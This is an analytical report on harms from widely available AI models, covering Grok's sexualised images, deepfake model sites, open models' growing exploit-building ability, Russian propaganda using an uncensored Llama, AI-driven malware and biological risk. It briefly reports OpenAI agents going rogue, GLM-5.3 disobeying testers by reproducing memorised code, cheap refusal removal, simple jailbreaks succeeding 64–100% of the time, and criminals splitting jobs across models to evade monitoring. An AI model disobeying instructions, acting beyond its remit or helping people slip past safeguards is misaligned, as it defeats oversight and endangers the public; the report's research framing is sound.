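The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that Musk had sued over earlier research, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the group classed 12,995 of them as sexualised and estimated a total of about 3 million. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which implied more than 23,000 in total. The group's definition of "sexualised" covered images of men,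 women and children, including those in swimwear. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) reported that 53% of a third sample, of over 20,000 images, showed people in minimal clothing.

Allowing for their different definitions, the three estimates agree fairly well. But they count sexualised images, not victims. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that the Center for Countering Digital Hate did not examine the original photographs or requests, or determine whether anyone had consented. Some users may have been editing pictures of themselves.

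X limited image creation on its site to paying users on 8 January, and the number of images fell sharply. On 14 January it blocked requests asking the Grok account for images of real people in revealing clothes, but the separate Grok app reportedly still undressed people, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

The restrictions didn't end the problem on X either. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, sampled about 2 million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March. They could analyse roughly 50,000 in which Grok had generated an image, and about 3% of these contained a sexual image of a real person made without consent. Of the people targeted, 23% were private individuals and 81% appeared to be women or girls.

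The 65% and 3% shares can't be compared directly, because Fontana and colleagues counted only conversations in which someone asked for a sexual image of a real person and Grok complied, a much narrower test than the one used in January. Automatic screening flagged 2,643 conversations, but after human annotation they estimated the number at about 1,500. Counts that rely heavily on automatic classification may therefore be too high.

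| | Open image tools | Grok on X |
|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | Use grew over several years, as hobbyists made add-ons and others built apps | Over 4.4 million images of all kinds in nine days |
| **Scale** | 34,439 "Celebrity" models and 14.9 million downloads on one site by December 2024; total images unknown | About 1.8 million to 3 million sexualised images in nine to eleven days |
| **Visibility** | Many models are public, but people can make images in private | Requests and images were public on X, but private in the app and on Grok's website |
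| **Remedy** | Sites can remove models, but downloaded copies still work | The company could restrict the feature for everyone, but not recall images that people had saved |

This doesn't show that Grok did more harm than open models, because nobody knows how many images people made with them on their own computers in those nine days. Conger and colleagues compare Grok with MrDeepFakes, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes, which hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. But those were explicit videos that people chose to publish on one site, while many of Grok's images showed people in swimwear.

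Grok was so fast because it removed most of the work. Fontana and colleagues point out that someone making a sexual deepfake used to have to find a tool, obtain a photograph, generate the image and publish it. On X, a user could do all four with one public reply, visible to the victim and her followers.

The good evidence about Grok also comes more from its public account than from the model being closed. Outsiders had no comparable record of what people made in the private app, and even on X their access depended partly on the company. Marsh wrote in *Sexualized images on X* that X had blocked research by his organisation, AlgorithmWatch, and that the trade in such images on X went well beyond Grok.

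A closed system has at least one company to put pressure on. Governments in several countries opened investigations, and the European Commission began formal proceedings against X under the EU's Digital Services Act. Apple threatened to remove Grok from its App Store, according to a letter cited in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026). Restricting the feature did less for people whose pictures were already online. Fontana and colleagues cite an earlier test in which researchers reported non-consensual sexual images to X. X removed none of them within three weeks, although it quickly removed images reported for breach of copyright.

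### Attempts to restrict the open tools

Nobody can change every downloaded copy of Stable Diffusion, so campaigners and governments have focused on the sites that share models and images, the firms that process those sites' payments, and the people who make abusive material.

Civitai's ban on sexual depictions of real people used to have a large gap. Hawkins and colleagues found that in practice it applied only to the images on display, so a model that could produce such depictions was allowed if its sample images were not sexual. Hugging Face's written rules were stricter, yet the researchers still found almost 200 deepfake models there. Civitai was better at enforcing its ban on models for making realistic images of children, and the researchers found no such models there.

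In spring 2025, Civitai banned all models of real people. As the previous section described, enthusiasts had saved thousands of models and moved many to other sites. When mainstream payment processors withdrew from Civitai, it turned to cryptocurrency, according to *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). *Video Deepfake Abuse* argues that such obstacles are still worthwhile because they deter people with little skill or patience. Its comparison of DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion gives that argument some support, but removing a model after thousands of people have it is a weaker obstacle than never releasing it.

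Britain has gone furthest in targeting the models themselves. It is now illegal there to adapt or distribute AI models designed to generate child abuse imagery (bdnews24.com, 2026). The Internet Watch Foundation wrote in March 2026 that the United States had no federal law explicitly banning such models, and that the EU was still negotiating one. The foundation has welcomed a British plan to let approved bodies test models for this risk, but wants the government to require companies to test them before release. The rise in images in early 2026 doesn't show whether the British law works, because the foundation searches worldwide and doesn't separately count images made by people in Britain.

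Researchers have measured the effect of one major intervention in the United States. The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires websites to remove them when a victim asks. The House of Representatives passed it on 28 April 2025. A week later MrDeepFakes closed, saying a crucial service provider had ended its service.

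Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied what happened next on three other sites: the forum 4chan and two that they left unnamed to avoid sending them visitors. They tracked weekly activity from November 2024 to September 2025. For each site, they used activity in other kinds of pornography to estimate how much deepfake activity there would have been without the two events. Deepfake activity matched or exceeded that estimate on all three sites, and they found no sign that the sites were taking images down.

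The researchers conclude that activity moved from one site to another instead of falling. That fits what happened to Civitai's models, but the study doesn't show whether total activity rose or fell, because it doesn't compare the increases with the activity lost when MrDeepFakes closed. On one of the sites, the rise began before either event. Better AI tools could also have increased deepfakes without affecting other pornography, and that increase would be hard to separate from the effect of the closure using the study's method. Websites had until May 2026 to set up the removal process that the Act requires, so the study mostly measured how people reacted to the prospect of the law.

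## What happened when open models learned to build cyberattacks?

Researchers can count deepfake models because people share them on public websites, but criminals who break into computer networks seldom reveal which tools they used. For years, the argument about open models and hacking therefore rested mostly on predictions. Some of those predictions became testable in 2026. In April, Anthropic announced that it would not release a new model to the general public because it was so good at hacking, and commentators warned of disaster if criminals got hold of it. By the end of August, anyone could download an open model that performed nearly as well as Anthropic's in some tests.

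A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that could let someone misuse it, and an exploit is working code that takes advantage of the flaw. Finding vulnerabilities helps defenders as well as attackers, because a company has to know about a flaw to fix it. Defenders sometimes build exploits too, to learn how serious a flaw is.

### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic analysis (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), calls it the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself. Through Project Glasswing, the company offered the model only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Anthropic expected other developers to produce similar models soon and wanted defenders to have a head start.

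Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, later collected some of that month's warnings in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). Anthropic had written that the fallout "could be severe" if such abilities spread to people who would not use them safely. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host, said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got Mythos. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expected "chaos". *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) was more specific. It forecast on 28 April that attackers would probably exploit more known but unpatched flaws over the following months, raising the risk of large-scale disruption and data breaches.

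The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. The Axios article *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that security researchers thought the model made advanced hacking much cheaper and more accessible, although much of the AI-made malware found in real attacks so far was not very good.

On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had specifically trained to find vulnerabilities. The company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). During that time, only selected security partners could use it. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told the journalists Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had previously said publicly that it was delaying weights for safety reasons.

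This was a staged release, like Glasswing, but much shorter, and it ended with Z.ai publishing GLM-5.3's weights for everyone under the permissive MIT licence. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts the release with the permanent restrictions at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of hacking.

Two weeks gave the partners some time to look for flaws in their own software, but it could not make the safeguards permanent. Z.ai told Baptista and Chen that it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only that training comes with the weights. *we have a year to fix security everywhere* (jyn, 2026), a programmer's blog post from 4 September, links to a copy of a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, from which somebody had already removed the refusals.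 Z.ai had released GLM-5.3-Flash only the week before, and it ran on hardware costing roughly $5,000 to $15,000.

### Measuring the gap

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, to find out how many months earlier closed models had reached the same level. The tests were for its July analysis, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

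The institute first gave the models 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill. Someone with a technical background but little security experience could do eighteen of them, while the hardest eight required at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

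AISI also tested whether the models could plan and carry out a long attack on simulated computer networks by themselves. One test simulates a company network of about 20 machines and requires a 32-step attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best closed models at hacking even when it came out.

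AISI gives less weight to the network results because it has fewer networks than tasks. When a model stalled, the testers also couldn't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had failed to keep a long plan going. Nobody was defending the networks, so a model that gets through one might still set off an alarm at a real bank within minutes.

From these results, AISI put the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. It thought it had slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to get the best out of them. But it warned that the result did not predict whether open models would match the much larger jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

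The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar result for GLM-5.2 that month. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model was similar to Opus 4.6, from February, in hacking ability, but closer to GPT-5.2, from the previous December, in overall ability. So GLM-5.2 was nearer to the best closed models in hacking than in general. The two institutes later jointly tested another open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3. It outperformed GLM-5.2 in these preliminary tests, and CAISI reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits.

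GLM-5.3 was the first open model to raise the question AISI had left unanswered. In September, CAISI judged it the most capable open-weight model yet for cybersecurity tasks and estimated that it was about four months behind the leading US systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model's ability to develop exploits was more than double its predecessor's, as 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reported.

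### Anthropic's tests of a competitor

*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports the results of Anthropic's own comparison of GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview, published on 29 September. In one test, the models had to build complete exploits for known flaws in a component of the Chrome browser. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (about 12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (about 14%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

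The other test had 100 tasks based on open-source programs, and the models had to take full control of the program in each. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% of the tasks and Mythos Preview in 6%. Both scores are low, but GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had scored zero, and Anthropic concluded that GLM-5.3 had crossed a threshold. An Anthropic researcher also had GLM-5.3 work on a copy of a popular browser for a day, which took less than an hour of the researcher's own time. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a working attack.

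Fasano and colleagues then tried to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards. Simple methods worked between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same methods failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place. They concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increased what malicious hackers could do, but could also help defenders.

Anthropic sells closed models and competes with Z.ai, so it has a commercial interest in showing that an open rival is dangerous, and it also chose the tests. But people with no such interest found much the same thing about the safeguards. The security research firm Irregular told GLM-5.3 to carry out a range of offensive tasks, and the model refused none of them, according to AsiaOne. Vonk estimates that removing the model's refusals altogether costs about $1,200.

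There is better reason to doubt that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models. Irregular gave it 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, and it completed three at least once. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine out of ten in a separate assessment, although the scenarios were not identical. In other tests, Irregular also caught GLM-5.3 reproducing code from memory after the testers had told it not to. A model that does this could score well on published flaws but do worse on new ones.

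### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page collecting the research organisation's work on the subject, puts open models 6 to 7 months behind closed ones in hacking ability as of 16 October. That is a longer gap than either government institute gives for the newest model it assessed. Epoch AI found a gap of only four months in general ability. CAISI found the reverse pattern for GLM-5.2, which was closer to closed models in hacking than in general ability.

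| Who made the estimate | What it covers | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 on 70 short tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 in simulated networks | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2's hacking ability | About 4 months, from the release date of the closed model it matched |
| CAISI, September | GLM-5.3's hacking ability | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October | Hacking ability of open-weight models | 6 to 7 months |
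| Epoch AI, 2026 | General ability of the best open-weight models | 4 months on average since January |

The measured gap between open and proprietary models depends heavily on which part of hacking is tested. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 was about level with Anthropic's later Mythos 5 at finding flaws but well behind it at building attacks, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. The gap would therefore look larger on a test that required finished exploits than on one that mostly involved finding flaws. AISI's two figures for GLM-5.2 show how much longer the gap can be when a model has to carry out a whole attack.

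The estimated gap also depends on which closed model is used for comparison. Mythos Preview was just under five months old when Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, so a tester who thought the two were equal would report a gap of that length. A tester who thought GLM-5.3 matched only an older model would report a longer one. Testers could also disagree about whether to measure from the date a company announces a model, lets selected partners use it or lets ordinary customers buy it.

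People also calculate the gap between open and closed models in different ways. Suppose closed models reach one level of ability in January and a higher one in June, and a single open model passes both in November. Open models reached the lower level ten months late and the higher one five months late, so the gap could be ten months, five months or an average. *how far behind are open models*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, explains that the analysts' method gave one open model, Kimi K2.5, a gap of ten months for this kind of reason, although the model was less than ten months behind.

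None of these figures measures harm. AISI cares about the gap because it gives defenders with access to the best closed models time to prepare before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. The Astral Codex Ten post *Open Questions On Open Weights* similarly argues that if closed models stay about six months ahead, people can use them to prepare for the danger of AI systems taking over. The post presents deliberate misuse by humans as more troubling.

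A gap of four months would be plenty for an organisation that installs updates every week, but a hospital that must test every update against its scanners might need longer.

### The Firefox experiment

In October, Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could attack software that millions of people were using. Mozilla develops its Firefox browser in public, so the code that fixes a flaw can appear before the update reaches users. An attacker who studies the fix may be able to work out the flaw and exploit it in the meantime. This used to take a lot of time and expertise, or special access to a closed model.

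In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) imitated an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. They gave GLM-5.3 only the information available when each version of Firefox came out and allowed it up to 48 hours. For each of the six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October, the model built a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking on anything. The fastest attempt took 12 hours.

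Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, after the researchers had spent heavily on building a realistic test environment and running preliminary trials. Their total spending on Firefox exceeded $100,000. A criminal wouldn't need to repeat all of that work but would need to do some of it or get it from somebody else.

Memorization is unlikely to explain the results, because Mozilla published these repairs after Z.ai had released the model. The researchers also used GLM-5.3 through several hosts, including Z.ai, and none of them blocked the work. The researchers had described it as a security exercise, but they say that nothing else distinguished it from a real attack. So a host may not notice when someone misuses a model it runs.

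The team's attempts to attack Chrome failed, even though it also spent about $100,000 on computing for them. In Anthropic's test, GLM-5.3 did build exploits for a component of Chrome, but Anthropic had supplied the flaw, and the model needed to defeat only that component. Ament and colleagues don't take the failure as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since an attempt with better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed.

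Even the Firefox attacks would have needed further steps to cause harm. Lambert points out that a real attacker would also have to set up the website and wait for people to visit it. The latest attacks also depended on a second, unpublished flaw, which the researchers reported to Mozilla and Mozilla fixed on 27 October. Ament and colleagues recommend releasing updates faster and keeping repairs private until they are ready to install. They do not say whether open models will help attackers or defenders more overall.

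### Would an open Mythos have been "fine"?

Lambert had argued against restricting open models since the spring. In his first response to Mythos, Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he admitted that the case was more nuanced than earlier scares about more hypothetical dangers, such as the one over GPT-4.

By early October he was more confident. He wrote that GLM-5.3 had crossed the same threshold as Mythos, that its weights had been available for over a month, and that there was "little public evidence that much has changed". He thought the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April. The release would have accelerated what was already happening, leading to more attacks but not a new kind of danger. In his view, the people warning about open models had made a testable prediction that was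 on course to be proved wrong.

Some warnings were easier to test than others. Anthropic wrote that the effects "could be severe", which remains true even if nothing happens. Wiblin made a stronger claim, but he was talking about criminals getting Mythos in April. Instead, they could get GLM-5.3 at the end of August, after Glasswing's defenders had been searching critical software for months. A quiet September could mean that the warnings were exaggerated, or that they were right and the defenders' head start worked.

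September's events therefore do not show what would have happened in April. A month is also a short time, since attackers have to learn how to use a new model and companies often discover a break-in long after it happened.

A rush of announcements about critical vulnerabilities followed, which some people called "Black October". The vulnerabilities included one nicknamed PHP2Shell and others in GitLab, a service where programmers store code. At the end of the month, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals amid suspicions that hackers had stolen billions. On 25 October, in *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (Lambert, 2026), Lambert and his co-host Florian Brand asked whether they had been wrong, and why security experts talked about these events so differently from AI experts.

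Five days later Lambert largely stood by what he had written, but said he was nervous about it and was not a security expert. He expected the whole industry to be forced into an expensive change in how people work with software, and was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for it. He also gave more credit to those who had spoken reasonably about a new era of instability. So far, he wrote, the chaos had been confined to people running large digital products, though that could change.

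By then the two sides agreed more than their language suggested. Lambert accepted that attacks would increase and repairs would be costly, which is close to Mowshowitz's "chaos". They still disagreed about whether ordinary people would lose essential services, and nothing that happened in October resolved that disagreement.

### Reading the October surge

A disclosed vulnerability is a flaw that someone has reported, often so that users will install the fix. Defenders now use AI to find flaws too. Besides Glasswing's 10,000, Z.ai said GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 in 269 software projects, according to eWeek. Z.ai also launched OpenVuln, a service that scans code for flaws with the model, according to a WIRED article reposted by traeai. Disclosures would therefore have risen even if no criminal had used an open model.

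The surge can still do harm. The Firefox experiment suggests that each published repair can also help an attacker, at least until users install it. A month with many disclosures could therefore make software safer in the long run but more exposed for a few weeks. Lambert cites a report that security emergency responders were under strain, but he sees this as a sign that the system was working.

Actual break-ins would be better evidence, but investigators can seldom tell which ones involved an open model. Cryptocurrency thefts are especially hard to interpret because, as Lambert notes, the industry had a long history of them before these models existed.

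Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reported that by 6 October nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. He relied on Lambert's account, so his report is not independent confirmation, and it predates the October surge. The lack of attributed attacks is evidence against the idea that releasing the weights would cause immediate and obvious disaster. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary crime, since a thief who used GLM-5.3 on a private machine would have no reason to mention it.

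### Who gains more, attackers or defenders?

Joshua Saxe, who writes about AI and security, argues in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity* that policymakers must ask whether attackers or defenders gain more from each way of releasing a model. He thinks restrictions are mistaken because defenders gain more from access. Strict guardrails, or diverting security questions to weaker models, also hinder start-ups and independent researchers who build defences, because a small firm checking its own payment system may ask a chatbot the same questions as someone planning to rob it.

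Saxe doesn't think open models are harmless, though. His *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* describes criminals managing teams of hacking agents, which would do most of the work of breaking into a network and spreading through it. He argues that no single task holds back today's criminal economy, but that privately run AI could transform it by helping with many tasks at once. The two positions are compatible, because if criminals can already run a capable model in private, withholding a better one from defenders may make things worse.

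Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* also argues that open models narrow the gap between attackers and defenders by giving defenders the same abilities that are available to attackers. Hugging Face depends on open models for its business, but it has some experience using them for defense. In July it used GLM-5.2 to contain an intrusion by OpenAI's agents, as Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue*.

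Low prices help both defenders and attackers. In AISI's tests, a long run in a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At the lower prices, a charity could afford to check its website for weaknesses far more often, and a criminal could afford many more failed attempts.

Defenders have one large advantage because a single repair can protect everyone who installs it. People whose browser updates itself every week get the repair quickly. A dentist's office with an old server and no technical staff may never install it, and attackers can use the published repair to find the server's flaw. Whether defenders gain more than attackers therefore probably depends on how quickly they can install repairs.

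Some people who take the threat seriously still think it is too late to keep such models from criminals. Tom Uren called the effort "an unwinnable battle" in Lawfare in June, before GLM-5.3 existed. He wanted governments to put less effort into guardrails and export bans and more into securing their own systems and those of private companies, on the assumption that everyone would eventually have a model as capable as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer.

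## What other harms arise from widely available models?

People other than hackers can use a model that nobody monitors. A Russian propaganda network has used one to fill fake news sites, and malicious programs have queried open models for instructions during an attack. Governments worry that a model could help somebody make a biological weapon. Open models may also harm well-meaning users, such as a student who downloads a model with a virus hidden in the file.

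Investigators have caught people using open models for some of these purposes, but can rarely show how much difference the model made. For others, researchers have shown only that misuse is possible.

### Propaganda

A language model can rewrite a news story in seconds, in many languages and with whatever slant the user wants. Someone running a fake news site can use it to produce hundreds of stories about celebrities and new phones to run alongside an article accusing a politician of corruption. The site then looks more like a local newspaper, whereas the accusation would look suspicious as its only article.

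The best-documented case is CopyCop, a covert Russian network also known as Storm-1516. Recorded Future (2024), a company that tracks online threats, found it using generative AI to plagiarise mainstream news. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) reports that the network was much bigger a year later, having set up more than 300 websites between January and September 2025. Many posed as local news outlets in the United States, France and Germany. John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely runs the websites with support from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency.

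By then, Dougan was very likely running the network's language model on his own servers. Recorded Future thinks it was one of two popular derivatives of Meta's Llama 3 whose makers had removed the refusals. Several clues suggest this. Some of CopyCop's articles still contained remarks from the model, including one that gave its knowledge cutoff as January 2023. A web address linked to Dougan had a login page for software for chatting with self-hosted models. Footage from a French television interview with him showed a script that called Ollama, a program for running models locally. Dougan had also told an audience in Moscow that he had asked TASS, the Russian state news agency, for articles to fine-tune Western models, and he mentioned an "uncensored" Llama.

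Investigators seldom know this much about which model a propagandist used. They do in this case mainly because the operators were careless and Dougan is talkative. A more discreet network could use the same model without leaving any of these clues.

Dougan complained at the Moscow event that no existing model was very good at promoting Russian news, because Western developers had built in their own bias. An operator who dislikes what a closed provider allows can take an open model and retrain it. This suggests that when providers ban propagandists, some of the misuse moves to open tools, although we can't tell from one network how often that happens. Recorded Future advises AI companies to track how influence operations use their products, but this tracking wouldn't reveal a model running on Dougan's servers.

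Removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following instructions, and CopyCop seems to have had trouble getting its open model to format articles correctly. One supposed exclusive about Russian plans to attack Ukrainian cities ended with the model's comment that "the tone is objective and factual".

It isn't clear how much the model helped. Recorded Future describes the changes in CopyCop's methods, including the use of self-hosted models, as marginal improvements. Of 35 new sites aimed at Americans, only six carried the network's own invented stories or were mentioned on social media. The other 29 only republished rewritten news. The model probably helped more with new languages, since the network began publishing in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili.

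The stories that spread furthest relied instead on forged documents, staged interviews and deepfake videos. One deepfake showed a teenage girl falsely accusing Armenia's prime minister of sexual abuse. Friendly influencers then shared the stories. Recorded Future doesn't connect the Llama models with the deepfake videos.

Recorded Future calls CopyCop's impact significant, but it is referring to reach. It rates the network's stories on the Breakout Scale, a six-step measure of how far propaganda spreads beyond where it started. The stories routinely reach the third or fourth step and have sometimes reached the fifth. The scale doesn't measure whether anyone changed their mind. Someone in Lyon might share a story about the French government secretly selling its energy company to a Ukrainian minister because she believes it, or because she finds it ridiculous. CopyCop is therefore good evidence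 that propagandists use open models, but not that the models have changed public opinion.

### Fraud and malicious software

A model without refusals will write a fake invoice or a romance scam letter when asked. Criminals who can't set up such a model themselves can pay somebody who has. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li et al., 2025) cites earlier research showing that criminals increasingly build malicious services on uncensored models. Researchers have had trouble studying these models, which are hard to identify among the huge number on Hugging Face.

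Cato Networks (2025), a security company, examined one such service, Nytheon AI. Whoever built it had chosen several freely available models, compressed them to run on ordinary hardware and given them all the same instructions to ignore restrictions. Customers could use it to write text and code or to analyse pictures. None of the models was new, so the sellers were charging for the work of choosing and combining them. The service's existence suggests that its sellers expected criminals to pay for it, but doesn't show how many people used it for fraud or what their victims lost.

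Some malicious programs consult a model while they are running. In July 2025, Ukraine's national response team for cyberattacks, CERT-UA, described one that it named LameHug. According to SSSCIP's *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), a notice from the agency that oversees the team, the attackers used a hijacked email account to write to government bodies, posing as a representative of a ministry. The attachment looked like a compressed PDF. Opening it started a program that asked a language model to turn written descriptions of tasks into computer commands. The program was designed to:

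- record the computer's hardware, running programs and network connections
- search the Documents, Downloads and Desktop folders for Office files, text files and PDFs
- send copies of those files to the attackers

CERT-UA linked the attack with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group controlled by Russian special services. The attack used Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model from Alibaba, according to a translation of CERT-UA's alert in the AI Incident Database. MITRE's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a widely used catalogue of hacking methods, describes the program as the first known malware to build a language model directly into its attack in this way.

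LameHug didn't run Qwen on the victim's computer, though. It sent its requests to a service on Hugging Face, so the attackers gave up the privacy of local use and may have left a record with the host. The program also depended on the host for its commands.

LameHug shows that attackers have used an open model against real targets, but not that the model made the attack more damaging. Any competent programmer could have written commands to copy someone's documents, and an ordinary program would have stolen the same files. The model might word a command differently each time, which could help LameHug get past antivirus software that looks for familiar commands. The security company Splunk describes LameHug as unusually sophisticated malware that adapts its behaviour in real time, but CERT-UA's alert suggests it is less sophisticated than that, because the descriptions it sent to the model were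 fixed in advance.

Newer malware is designed not to depend on one host. In September 2026, researchers described a program called CLOSEDQUORUM, which queries DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Google's Gemini before choosing its next action. It can keep running if it loses one of those services, according to TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026). Gemini is closed, while the other three come from developers known for open models. A company that noticed the requests could block them, but no single company could stop the program that way.

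Markovic (2026) reports in *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* that Cisco Talos, the research group that discovered the malware, has published a free set of tools for hunting malware that uses AI.

An attacker could avoid hosts altogether by running the model locally. PromptLock did this with the smaller version of OpenAI's gpt-oss. It is a proof of concept for ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment to release them. Splunk tested PromptLock on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory and eight processor cores, and described the computing power as more than a standard laptop or desktop would offer (Splunk's *PromptLock PoC Ransomware*). An attacker would therefore need either victims with powerful computers or a server of their own. PromptLock shows that criminals could use a model this way, but it isn't evidence that they have.

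Malware connected with AI has reached real organisations, but only in small numbers. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, searched customers' computers for a collection of such programs and found twelve of them, 3% of the collection, at organisations in three countries. Seven were versions of FunkSec, ransomware that several researchers believe was partly written with a language model. The findings don't show whether that model was open or closed. The collection also included ordinary malware disguised as AI apps, whose makers may not have used a model at all.

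This count could easily be too low, because it covers only one company's customers and can't include programs that nobody recognised as AI-related. If a criminal uses a private model to write code and then tidies it up, the finished program may look entirely human-written.

*LLMs & Ransomware*, an analysis by the security company SentinelOne, found that AI helps competent gangs work faster and in more languages, and helps beginners become capable sooner. The company had seen no fundamentally new kind of attack, but it saw a clear rise in criminals' interest in running open models locally, partly because providers then learn less about what the criminals are doing. Other criminals split a malicious job into harmless-looking pieces and give them to several models, so providers' monitoring also misses some misuse of closed systems.

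### Biological and chemical weapons

The worry is that a model could give someone without scientific training some of the help that an expert would. Much of the relevant science is already public, but laboratory work often fails for reasons that textbooks don't cover. A model that can suggest what went wrong might therefore matter more than one that only provides facts.

Researchers test this by giving people the same tasks with and without a model. If those with the model do better, the difference is called uplift. Early studies found little uplift. In January 2024, the American research organisation RAND reported that teams using a language model did not produce significantly more viable plans for a biological attack than teams using only the internet. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site ran a laboratory trial with novices. Those with access to language models were not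 significantly more likely to complete a series of virus-related tasks, although they did slightly better on most of the individual tasks.

Experts had meanwhile become more worried. In December 2025, Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey argued in a RAND paper that current models do increase the risk of biological weapons. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), which cites their paper, estimates how smaller wars might affect the danger of catastrophic terrorism. It warns that the true effect could be lower than its estimate or much higher, particularly for biological attacks.

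These findings are compatible because the trials measured how groups of novices did on particular tasks with the models of the time, while Brent and McKelvey were judging what a determined person might manage. The best open models of late 2026 are also probably more capable than anything the novices used in 2025, so a null result with the older models is weak evidence that newer ones are safe.

Developers have trouble ruling out the danger even for their own closed models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that Anthropic, after extensive tests, could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately well-resourced state develop weapons of mass destruction. This does not show that the model would help. But if an open model reached the same level, people could run it locally, beyond the reach of any filters or monitoring.

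CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 tested how readily models answer sensitive biological questions. The open model answered more often and in more detail than the American models in the comparison, though less often than other Chinese models. The testers ran GLM-5.2 from its downloaded weights and the American models with their companies' filters switched on. The difference therefore reflects the filters as well as the models' training, but users would see the same difference in practice.

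CAISI measured whether GLM-5.2 answered and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct, so a confident but useless reply would have counted against the model. But CAISI also didn't test copies with the refusals removed or fine-tuned to be as dangerous as possible, so people could probably get more dangerous help from the model than these results suggest.

Biological design tools also pose risks. They are trained on data such as protein or DNA sequences, and scientists use them to design new molecules, including medicines. According to BISI's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by a large international group of experts, 23% of the best-performing tools have high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those are fully open source. About one in seven of the best tools is therefore both open and potentially dangerous. Only 3% of 375 surveyed tools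 had any safeguards.

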